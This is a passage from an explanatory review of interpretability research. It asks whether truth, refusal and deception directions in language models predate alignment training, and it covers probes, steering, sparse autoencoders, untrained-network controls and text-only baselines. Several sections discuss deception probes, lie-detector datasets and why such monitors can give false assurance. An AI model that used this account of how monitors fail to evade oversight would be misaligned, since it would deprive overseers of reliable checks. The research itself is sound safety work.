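# Do truth, refusal and deception directions in language models exist before alignment training?

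## What an internal direction is and where it could come from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that properties of the sentence often vary along particular directions in the space of those numbers. They have reported directions for whether a statement is true, whether the model is about to refuse a request, whether its answer is deceptive, and whether it is writing in the voice of a malicious character. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported the well-known refusal direction for 13 chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

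Such directions interest people who work on AI safety because an engineer could monitor one for signs of dishonesty or push along it to change what the model does. Many of the models in these studies are finished assistants that were trained to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and that training may have created the directions. But a direction could also predate alignment training, follow from the network's design, or reflect only the words the researchers chose for their test sentences.

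### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of d numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update in each layer as two additions:

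x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on one token at a time. Each adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token an activation. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final token's activation into a score for every possible next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and d = 4096, a typical size for a small open model. Each of its activations is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

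A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If a prompt contains a statement and then a question about it, information about the statement can reach the answer only through the tokens that come after the statement. A network can therefore represent a property at one position in the prompt and fail to carry it to the position where it produces the answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses this constraint on information flow to trace where an answer goes wrong.

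### Pretraining and post-training

An untrained network has random weights. Pretraining adjusts them so that the network predicts the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives and has no fixed role as an assistant. Post-training gives it that role. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example dialogues, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers and receives rewards for them.

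Olmo 3 is a useful case because its developers published the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected data, then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Post-training with SFT, DPO and RL then produces an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that writes out its reasoning first. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

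Two details of this recipe complicate any comparison of a base model with its assistant. The developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data, so the base model has already seen the kind of text an assistant writes. Also, most of the post-training data that they describe are for mathematics, coding, function calling and general conversation. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model honest, harmless or obedient to its rules, is only one part of post-training. Differences between Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Instruct therefore come from post-training as a whole, and attributing them to alignment training takes further work.

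### Finding a direction and pushing along it

Suppose a researcher has activations from true and false statements. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry h_i of an activation h by a weight w_i and adds up the products:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is that weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A fitting procedure such as logistic regression chooses w and b using labelled examples, and the researcher then scores the probe on examples that were not used for fitting. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher value than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

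The difference in means is simpler. It is the average activation on the true statements minus the average on the false ones:

v = mean(h, true) − mean(h, false)

Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model runs, with a number α that sets the strength:

h′ = h + αv

An invented network with d = 2 shows how these differ. Two false statements have activations (0, 0) and (4, 4), and their true counterparts have (2, 0) and (6, 4). The second statement of each kind is longer, which adds 4 to both numbers. The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 0). It is a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of 0.75, because the short true statement scores below the long false one. The probe w = (1, −1) cancels the effect of length, so both false statements score 0 and both true statements score 2, for an AUROC of 1.0.

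Steering the false activations by adding (2, 0) moves them to (2, 0) and (6, 4), the same activations as the true statements. Adding the probe direction instead moves them to (1, −1) and (5, 3). The probe classifies both of these points as true, but no statement produced them.

Real models show the same split. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions in three post-trained models, from a probe that corrects for the spread within each class to the plain difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' answers only 21–64% as far as the difference in means did, with the disturbance to unrelated text held equal. So "the truth direction" is ambiguous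 unless we know how the researcher computed it, and two studies that disagree about where it comes from may have measured different vectors.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without the labels that probes and differences in means need. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. An encoder computes a strength for every entry, training pushes nearly all of the strengths to zero, and a decoder adds up the remaining directions to rebuild the activation as closely as it can. People then look at the texts that activate an entry and name it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, an entry in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased its strength, the model's text drifted towards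 the topic of the bridge. The same dictionary had entries that its makers labelled deception and sycophancy. Because these labels come from human inspection, they need testing as much as a probe does.

### Readable, steerable, used

Papers often conflate three claims about a direction. A property is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the activations. A direction is *steerable* if adding it to the activations changes what the model does. A direction is *used* if the model's computation depends on it without any intervention. Most readers care about the last claim, which neither of the others establishes.

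A probe can read truth from the invented network, and steering can change its answers, even if the network doesn't use truth to answer. Suppose its later layers depend only on the second number and favour the answer "true" when that number is low. Each true statement has the same second number as its false counterpart, so the network's answers don't depend on whether a statement is true. The probe still scores 1.0, and steering with the probe direction (1, −1) still pushes the answer towards "true" because it lowers the second number. A researcher who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that the network has a truth direction that drives its behaviour.

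In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in a real network. They studied activation patching, a technique related to steering that copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. A misleading direction combines one component that tracks the property but doesn't affect the output and a dormant one that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary with the property. They found an example in a language model, in a layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. Other researchers dispute that interpretation, and Makelov and colleagues think patching in the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

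A sensible check is to copy the whole activation as well. In the invented network, copying only the component along (1, −1) changes the answer, but copying the whole activation (2, 0) over (0, 0) does not, because the second number, which determines the answer, stays the same. Copying the whole activation also copies the component along (1, 1), which pushes the answer back by the same amount. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of the components add up to the effect of the whole in general, to a first approximation. On a film-review task in six small models, a direction trained for maximum effect at the last state before the output moved the answer two to almost five times as far as swapping the entire input did. A large steering effect is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction when someone has optimized the direction to have that effect.

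Probes also regularly detect properties that the model does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it. According to *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), ordinary probes pick up directions with little downstream effect. Restricting the probes to influential directions improved steering by a median of 17% in a Llama model and 118% in a Gemma model, with little loss in detection. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, the probe's confidence on a case did not predict whether steering would help in that case (r = −0.002).

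A null result in steering deserves the same caution. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe that scored perfectly, but adding its direction to the model's activations produced no orderly change in behaviour. The model already gave no truthful answers in that setting, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthfulness. The additions were also small, at most 8.6% of the activation's typical length.

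The distinction matters when asking where a direction comes from, because the three claims can become true at different stages of training. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions on statements with and without negation. In every model, probes identified whether the statements were true with accuracy at or near ceiling. Several base models still gave answers that did not reflect this information, and post-training corrected those answers. In those models, truth was readable before post-training but its use in answers came at least partly from post-training, so the question of whether the truth direction exists before alignment training has no single answer.

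### Four possible sources

Suppose a probe on a chat model separates honest from deceptive replies. Four things could have produced the result, alone or together.

| Source | How it produces the result | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the data | The two sets of texts differ in vocabulary, length or format | A text-only baseline: a classifier that sees the words and no activations |
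| Architecture | Even random layers turn different texts into different activations, which a probe can separate | The same probe on an untrained network of the same design |
| Pretraining | Predicting text taught the network something about the property | The base model against the untrained network and the text-only baseline |
| Alignment training | Training for honesty or harmlessness created or reshaped the direction | Checkpoints just before and after that training, or two runs that differ only in the alignment data |

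A higher probe score on the assistant than on the base model means little if counting words works as well as probing either model. In Laubrock's main material, probes could tell German texts written by people from texts written by AI, but so could classifiers that saw only short runs of words. A good probe score on that task therefore gives no reason to think the model represents authorship as anything beyond style.

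However, the model may still compute the property even when the baseline is strong. If a word counter and a probe both reach 0.95, the data cannot show whether the model computes it, but data with the giveaway words balanced across the two sets could.

Researchers can test a base model for a property in two ways. They can fit a new probe in the base model, which tests whether the property is readable there, or they can apply the assistant's direction unchanged, which tests whether that particular direction already existed. A property can pass the first test and fail the second if post-training moved it to a new direction.

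### Artifacts and inherited features

A direction that alignment training did not create may be an artifact or an inherited feature. An artifact is a finding that the same method would produce even if the model did not compute the property. For example, a "deception direction" that responds to the phrase "I pretended" is an artifact, and it will fail on deceptive text that lacks the phrase. An inherited feature is a real feature that the model learned in pretraining. Learning something about which statements are true would help a network predict encyclopedias, arguments and corrections, so a truth direction could form this way. It would be as real as one created by alignment training, and someone who attributed it to alignment training would be wrong only about its origin. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, interpret their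 persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice or flattery, as inherited.

A monitor built on an artifact gives false assurance and should be removed. One built on an inherited feature may work well, but its existence doesn't show whether the alignment training succeeded, because the base model would have passed the same test.

### Random directions and chance cosines

The usual test of whether two directions u and v are "the same" is their cosine, the weighted sum u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Judging a cosine of, say, 0.1 between a base model's truth direction and the assistant's requires knowing what cosine two random directions would have.

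When a vector of length 1 is drawn uniformly from all directions in d dimensions, its cosine with a fixed direction has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed direction is the first axis, the cosine is the vector's first entry. The squares of the d entries sum to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. For d = 4096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from 0.

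For the same reason, a near-zero cosine between a truth direction and a refusal direction does not show that the model represents the two separately in any interesting way. Lee and colleagues point out that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a space this large. Cosines also depend on the scale of the axes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that a cosine requires a choice of geometry, whereas a difference in means does not.

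Real activations share a large common component and sit in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found that two random activations of the same type, text or image, had a cosine of about 0.75 in the middle layers of their model. Each activation can be written as m + e, where m is common to all inputs and e is specific to one. If the specific parts have equal length and are at right angles to m and to each other, the cosine of two activations is |m|²/(|m|² + |e|²). This equals 0.75 when the common part holds three quarters of the squared length.

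Averaging over tokens makes this worse, because the specific parts cancel while the common part m remains. For averages over n₁ and n₂ tokens, *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) gives the approximation 1 − ½ρ(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where ρ is the ratio of specific to common squared length. With ρ = 1/3 and 100 tokens on each side, two unrelated texts have an expected cosine of about 0.997. Comparing that value with a chance level of 0.016 would wrongly suggest that the texts are closely related.

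Subtracting the overall mean first removes m, and a difference in means removes it automatically. The remaining activations still vary far more along some directions than others, and a direction computed from data tends to fall among the high-variance ones. This also weakens the usual control for steering, in which researchers add a random direction of comparable strength and check that it has less effect. The control is not very demanding, but it is worth running because random directions do have effects. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting ignorance, a random direction with the same side effect raised abstentions on shaky wrong answers by 1 to 9 percentage points, compared with 18 to 44 for the real one.

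*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to make the model Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with a user's mistakes. It compared this vector with three kinds of control at an equal side effect on neutral text. The real vector scored 4.23 on the paper's measure of behaviour.

| Control direction | Standard deviation of its cosine with the real vector | Effect that 5% of draws exceeded | Draws that beat the real vector |
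|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight directions of largest variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Built from the same text pairs, with the sign of each pair's difference drawn at random | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

A cosine of 0.3 with the real vector is about 21 standard deviations from zero by the first row, but less than one by the second. In the third row, all four draws that beat the real vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it, so they were close to being copies of it and their wins prove little.

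Better controls keep the shape of the data and remove only its link to the property. *Context Is King* (2026) shuffles the labels on the real average activations, which preserves the cone. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls. Random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations test whether any typical direction would change the output, and directions fitted to shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone would. None of these controls changes the network, so a direction that beats every alternative inside a trained model may still score well because of the architecture. Testing for that requires networks with random weights, preferably enough of them for a significance test.

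## What untrained networks already show

If a probe can read a property from a network with random weights, neither pretraining nor alignment training can explain the result. Researchers have found many such properties, mostly ones that depend on which words a text contains. But in the one direct test on truth, the probes did little better than guessing.

### How random weights keep track of words

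A transformer first converts each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. In an untrained network the embeddings are random, so the vector for "steal" is no more similar to the vector for "rob" than to the vector for "cake". But random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each word still has its own direction, which is the same every time the word appears.

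Averaging these vectors preserves word counts. Suppose a text has n words, and word j, with embedding e_j, occurs c_j times. The average embedding h and its score under a probe w are

h = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …) / n

w·h = (c₁(w·e₁) + c₂(w·e₂) + …) / n

The score is a weighted word count in which word j has the weight w·e_j. If the texts use no more distinct words than the network has dimensions, we can choose w to give each word any weight we like. A linear probe on the average can then match any linear classifier on word frequencies.

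With more words than dimensions, this holds only approximately, but the approximation is good. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and d = 4096, and let w be the sum of the embeddings of 50 words typical of harmful requests. Each of those words scores about 1. Any other word scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50/4096), or 0.11. Over a 20-word prompt, the summed errors have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a single word from the list still stands out by two standard deviations. A fitted probe does better because it can adjust w to cancel the errors for the words that actually occur.

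Researchers usually probe the activation of the last token. This activation contains something similar to an average of the text's embeddings, because each attention block adds a weighted average of transformed vectors from the earlier tokens. In a random network the attention weights are arbitrary, but information from earlier in the text still reaches the last token.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how much information about a change to one sentence reaches later tokens. They gave the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and trained a linear probe to tell from the last token which sentence they had altered. Before the model had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. In a separate test on three random networks,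 accuracy was 31.5% just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, where guessing would give 11.1%. The added vectors were four to eight times as long as a typical activation, so a changed word should be harder to detect. After the model had been pretrained on 8.4 billion tokens, the first probe's accuracy rose to 98.3%.

### A vocabulary of four words

A toy language has four statements and the words "fire", "ice", "hot" and "cold". A network with two dimensions might have the random embeddings fire = (2, 4), ice = (−2, 0), hot = (4, −2) and cold = (0, 2).

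| Statement | Average embedding | Topic | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire hot | (3, 1) | fire | yes |
| fire cold | (1, 3) | fire | no |
| ice cold | (−1, 1) | ice | yes |
| ice hot | (1, −1) | ice | no |

The probe w = (1, 1) separates the two topics perfectly, scoring both fire statements 4 and both ice statements 0. It works because one word marks the topic, even though the network has learned nothing about fire.

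By contrast, no linear probe can separate the two true statements from the two false ones. Each pair contains every word once, so both pairs average to (1, 1) and the difference in means is zero. The same result would hold for any embeddings in any number of dimensions, because it depends only on which words each pair contains.

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on the first three statements and tests it on "ice hot". The probe w = (0, −1) with b = 2 classifies all three training statements correctly, with scores of 1 and 1 for the true ones and −1 for the false one. But it gives "ice hot", which is false, the highest score of all, 3. Any other probe that fits the training set would also get "ice hot" wrong. Because the two pairs have equal sums, the fourth score always equals the sum of the two true scores minus the false one, which is positive for any such probe. The topic probe does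 classify "ice hot" correctly. If its first three scores are 4, 4 and 0, the fourth must be 0, which is the right score for its topic.

Perfect training accuracy is easy to get in real networks too. A probe fits n examples perfectly if it solves the n equations w·h_i + b = y_i, where y_i is the label. These equations have d + 1 unknowns, so when n is at most d + 1 a solution exists for any labels, unless the activations satisfy some exact relation like the one above. With d = 4096, a probe can fit random labels on 4,097 examples. A 1965 result by Thomas Cover implies that it can still separate half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples. High training accuracy on datasets this small is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the label, and probes need to be judged on held-out examples.

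A transformer's feed-forward blocks are non-linear, so they would break the exact relation in the four-word example and let a probe fit all four truth labels. But this would not help the probe classify a statement outside its training set, because random weights contain no information about whether ice is hot.

### Random encoders and saliency maps

Language researchers encountered this problem before large language models existed. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. For one task, they trained a small neural network as the probe to label each word's part of speech. They compared trained LSTMs with an untrained one and varied how much labelled data the probe received.

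| Labelled data for the probe | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained language model | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 93.8% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

When probes are trained on all the data, the trained network's advantage over the untrained one is only about three percentage points. With 1% of the data, the gap is 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than a lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognizing neighbouring words and memorizing which tags went with which combinations, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to name a word's neighbours, and the untrained network beat every trained one. Training had made the network worse at keeping track of exact words and better at representing grammar. A single accuracy figure from a large labelled set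 can hide this difference, and plotting accuracy against the amount of probe data would help reveal it.

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) combined pretrained word embeddings with random networks. On ten sentence-classification tasks, the best random network scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent, a trained encoder, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. Some of the random networks' success came from size alone. Randomly expanding the embeddings from 300 to 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy on classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8%, since a classifier with more inputs has more weights to fit. A fair comparison therefore needs a random network with as many dimensions as the trained one. Because the word embeddings were already trained, these scores are also higher than a fully random network would get.

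Around the same time, computer vision researchers began using random weights to test their tools. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning, so they could not have shown what the classifier had learned. Plain gradient maps did change, so they passed the test.

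Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check can depend on the images as well as on the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested plain and guided backpropagation on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both methods passed. Probes call for the same caution, because a random network's good or bad score on one dataset is weak evidence of how it would score on another.

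### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it cannot memorize them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs still find anything meaningful in a random network. They used Pythia, a family of open base models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model.

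| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | Also from the start of training |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token appears |

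The main measure was an automatic interpretability score called fuzzing. A language model reads texts that activate an SAE entry and describes the entry. It then reads new texts with some tokens marked and judges from the description whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the entry. The score is the AUROC of these judgements. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 entries from each SAE.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. SAEs also rebuilt the activations of both versions roughly equally well. The control fails even though its layers have their trained weights. It lacks only the consistent vector for each token that lets a random network keep track of words. Consistent embeddings therefore seem to matter more than trained layers for a good fuzzing score.

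The descriptions did differ in kind. For each entry, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is zero if the entry responds to a single token and rises as the activity spreads over more of them. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random versions, where most entries therefore responded to only one or a few tokens. The averages below are rough because they come from the individual entries that the paper prints for the largest model, and there are only two per layer.

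| Version | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–16: average (range) | Token entropy, layers 12 and 16: average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 (0.80–0.99) | 0.39 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 (0.62–0.97) | 0.05 |
| Noise control | 0.51 (0.46–0.57) | 0.57 |

One entry from a fully random network responded to the token "Christian", both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Its automatic description, which mentioned proper nouns and religion, makes it sound more abstract than it is. By contrast, an entry in layer 16 of the trained model responded to numbers in street addresses and scored 0.957 despite being active on many different tokens. Heap and colleagues found entries with both high entropy and a high score only in the trained model.

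There are two possible explanations for the random networks' good scores. The first is that text is already sparse, because any passage uses only a few of the many possible words. If the input is x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries and D is a dictionary of directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the dictionary but not the sparse pattern z, so a sparse autoencoder can still recover it. The second is that random non-linear layers make their inputs sparser. Small simulations support both explanations but don't settle which matters more in a transformer.

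Two earlier results did show a difference between trained and random networks. Automatic interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In Heap and colleagues' smallest models, the random versions also scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Board games are the other exception. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on models that predict moves in chess and Othello. Heap and colleagues say these SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from the trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from games because its rare words correspond to its concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

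The scoring method may matter as much as the subject. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether an SAE entry matched a known fact about the board, such as a knight on f3. The input lists only the moves, so a network has to compute where the pieces are. A fuzzing score can be high without such computation, and a detector for one token can score very well. On this reading the results agree, because a random network does well when the words alone are enough for a good score and much worse when it has to compute something from them.

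For safety research, a good interpretability score for an SAE entry labelled "deception" is therefore weak evidence, because a detector for the word "lie" would also score well, and a random network could contain one. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores do not show whether SAEs on trained models find anything more.

### Random dictionaries on trained models

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B) and made part of the SAE random, so their test answers a different question, although it sounds similar. One version of the SAE has fixed random directions in its dictionary and learns only when to use each one. Another has a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determines which texts activate a dictionary entry. In a third, the directions can move during training but must keep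 a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

These versions came close to ordinary SAEs on the standard measures:

| Measure | SAE with random parts | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a specific fact through the entries | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. But Korznikov and colleagues also found problems with ordinary SAEs when they tested them on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%.

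These results are a reason to distrust SAE dictionaries and the scores people use to defend them. They do not show whether a feature comes from training, because the activations came from trained models and contained whatever those models had learned. A random dictionary may do well because these activations have so much structure to pick up.

### Truth in a randomized Llama

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) ran the only direct test for truth directions in an untrained network. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, collected layer 12 activations on statements about which class an animal belongs to, and trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements. They tested the probes on the remaining 30%, with these results:

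| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.58 | 1.0 |

A support vector machine is another linear classifier, trained to separate the two classes by the widest gap. The AUROC of 0.58 may be noise. If a test set had 25 true and 25 false statements, for example, the AUROC of a probe that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

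Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is a product of pretraining, which is convincing for these statements. The perfect score came from the base model, so alignment training played no part in it, and neither the probes nor the architecture could have produced it alone. The conclusion also fits the four-word example, because whether an animal is a mammal depends on the pairing of the animal with the class, and a network has to learn that pairing.

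The experiment is small, though. It covers one dataset on a simple topic and one layer, which Bao and colleagues chose because the trained model separated true and false statements most clearly there. That layer need not be the best one for a random network. They also report no positive control, such as a probe for the animal's name. Without one, we can't tell whether the random network lacked only the facts or also failed to carry the words to the last token. In the second case, the probes would have failed on any property, even one they could have detected elsewhere in the network. Repeating the test with such a control on several datasets, layers and random initializations would take little work.

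### Refusal, harmfulness and deception

Two literature searches found no equivalent test for refusal or harmfulness directions. This gap is odd, because these are the directions on which a random network is most likely to do well. Neither search specifically covered deception, so a test for that may exist. What follows is a prediction from the mechanism above that still needs to be checked.

Researchers typically find a harmfulness or refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but the two sets differ in vocabulary and can also differ in more trivial ways. In the prompts that *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used to estimate a harm direction, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones. A classifier that checked only this would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.84 − 0.19)/2, or about 0.83. The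 study read the harm direction at the last token of the instruction. An untrained network's residual stream carries that token's embedding forward to every later layer, so a probe there should easily detect this difference. If researchers instead read the activation at a later token that all prompts share, the difference can reach that token only through attention, so the probe should score lower on an untrained network.

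Probes on trained models rely on such cues. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs were 99% accurate on data like their training set but only about 23–30% accurate on cleaned versions of the data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), however, describes probes for harmful requests that clearly outperformed classifiers using the words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. A random network should separate ordinary harmful and harmless prompts well but drop to about chance on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. If a trained network does better on those prompts, the difference would have to come from training.

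Deception datasets can have an even stronger cue. In one of the datasets in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), every truthful answer followed the default system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), and every false answer followed a prompt that told the model to play a character who gets facts wrong, so the label can be predicted from the system prompt alone. A "deception probe" trained on a random network should therefore score well on this dataset, as long as attention carries enough of the system prompt to the answer. The same study also put true and false answers under the same system prompt, which removes the cue and should make a probe on a random network do much worse.

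## What the wording of the test data gives away

Probing an untrained network shows how well a probe can predict the label from the words alone. A text-only baseline is a simpler check, using a classifier that sees only the words and needs no network. If this classifier predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe's score is not evidence that the model computes the property. Such baselines match published probes for a user's age or gender and nearly match many probes for harmful requests, but they explain very little of the best results on truth.

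### Counting words

Most baselines use n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or characters. Each text becomes a list of numbers, one for every n-gram in the training data. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, gives more weight to n-grams that few texts contain, so "explosive" counts for much more than "the". A logistic regression then learns one weight per n-gram.

For a fair comparison, the baseline should be trained on as many labelled examples as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.904 after training on about 5,000 examples, but 0.836 after training on 500.

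*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. It then reports the probe's lead over the stronger of the two. But the size of that lead is hard to interpret without the baseline. A lead of 0.04 is small over a baseline of 0.50, but over a baseline of 0.95 it is most of the 0.05 left to gain.

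### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with this by dividing a probe's lead by the largest lead it could have had. Let T be the property, I the full input and O a simpler description of the input, such as its word counts. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Var(T | O) is the variance in T that remains once O is known, and E averages it over inputs. The floor is the share of T's variance that the best possible predictor could explain from O, and the ceiling is the share it could explain from the whole input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and U is the fraction of the headroom that the probe recovers. For yes-or-no properties such as truth, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance.

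Test data leave no headroom when the wording gives the label away, because the simple description already reaches the highest possible score. They also leave none when the input doesn't contain the answer, because the highest possible score is then no better than the simple description's. In both cases, no probe score can show that the model adds anything to the simple description.

Equal raw scores can therefore mean different things. On Llama-2-7B, published probes explain 79% of the variance in dates for both historical figures and works of entertainment. The spelling of the names alone explains 60% for the figures but only 16% for the works, so U is 0.46 for the figures and 0.75 for the works.

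There is headroom because a classifier has to learn what the text means from a few thousand labelled examples. The words "Paris is in France" determine whether the statement is true, but a classifier that has never seen "Paris" before can't reliably label it. A model computes its activations from the same text, so they can't contain information that the text lacks, and the headroom measures what the model contributes through knowledge or computation.

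For language models, the floor and the ceiling are both estimates. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can make a positive U too low but never too high. The estimated floor could make U too high, because a better text classifier might raise the floor and so reduce U.

### Truth

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 models separate true statements from false ones along a direction that carries over between datasets. Garg trained text classifiers on word and character n-grams from the same statements. Guessing would score about 0.50 on each dataset.

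| Statements about | Accuracy from wording alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) |
| The same, negated | 0.45 (0.39–0.50) |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 0.56 (0.50–0.62) |
| Two city statements joined by "or" | 0.53 (0.48–0.59) |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.65 (0.52–0.76) |
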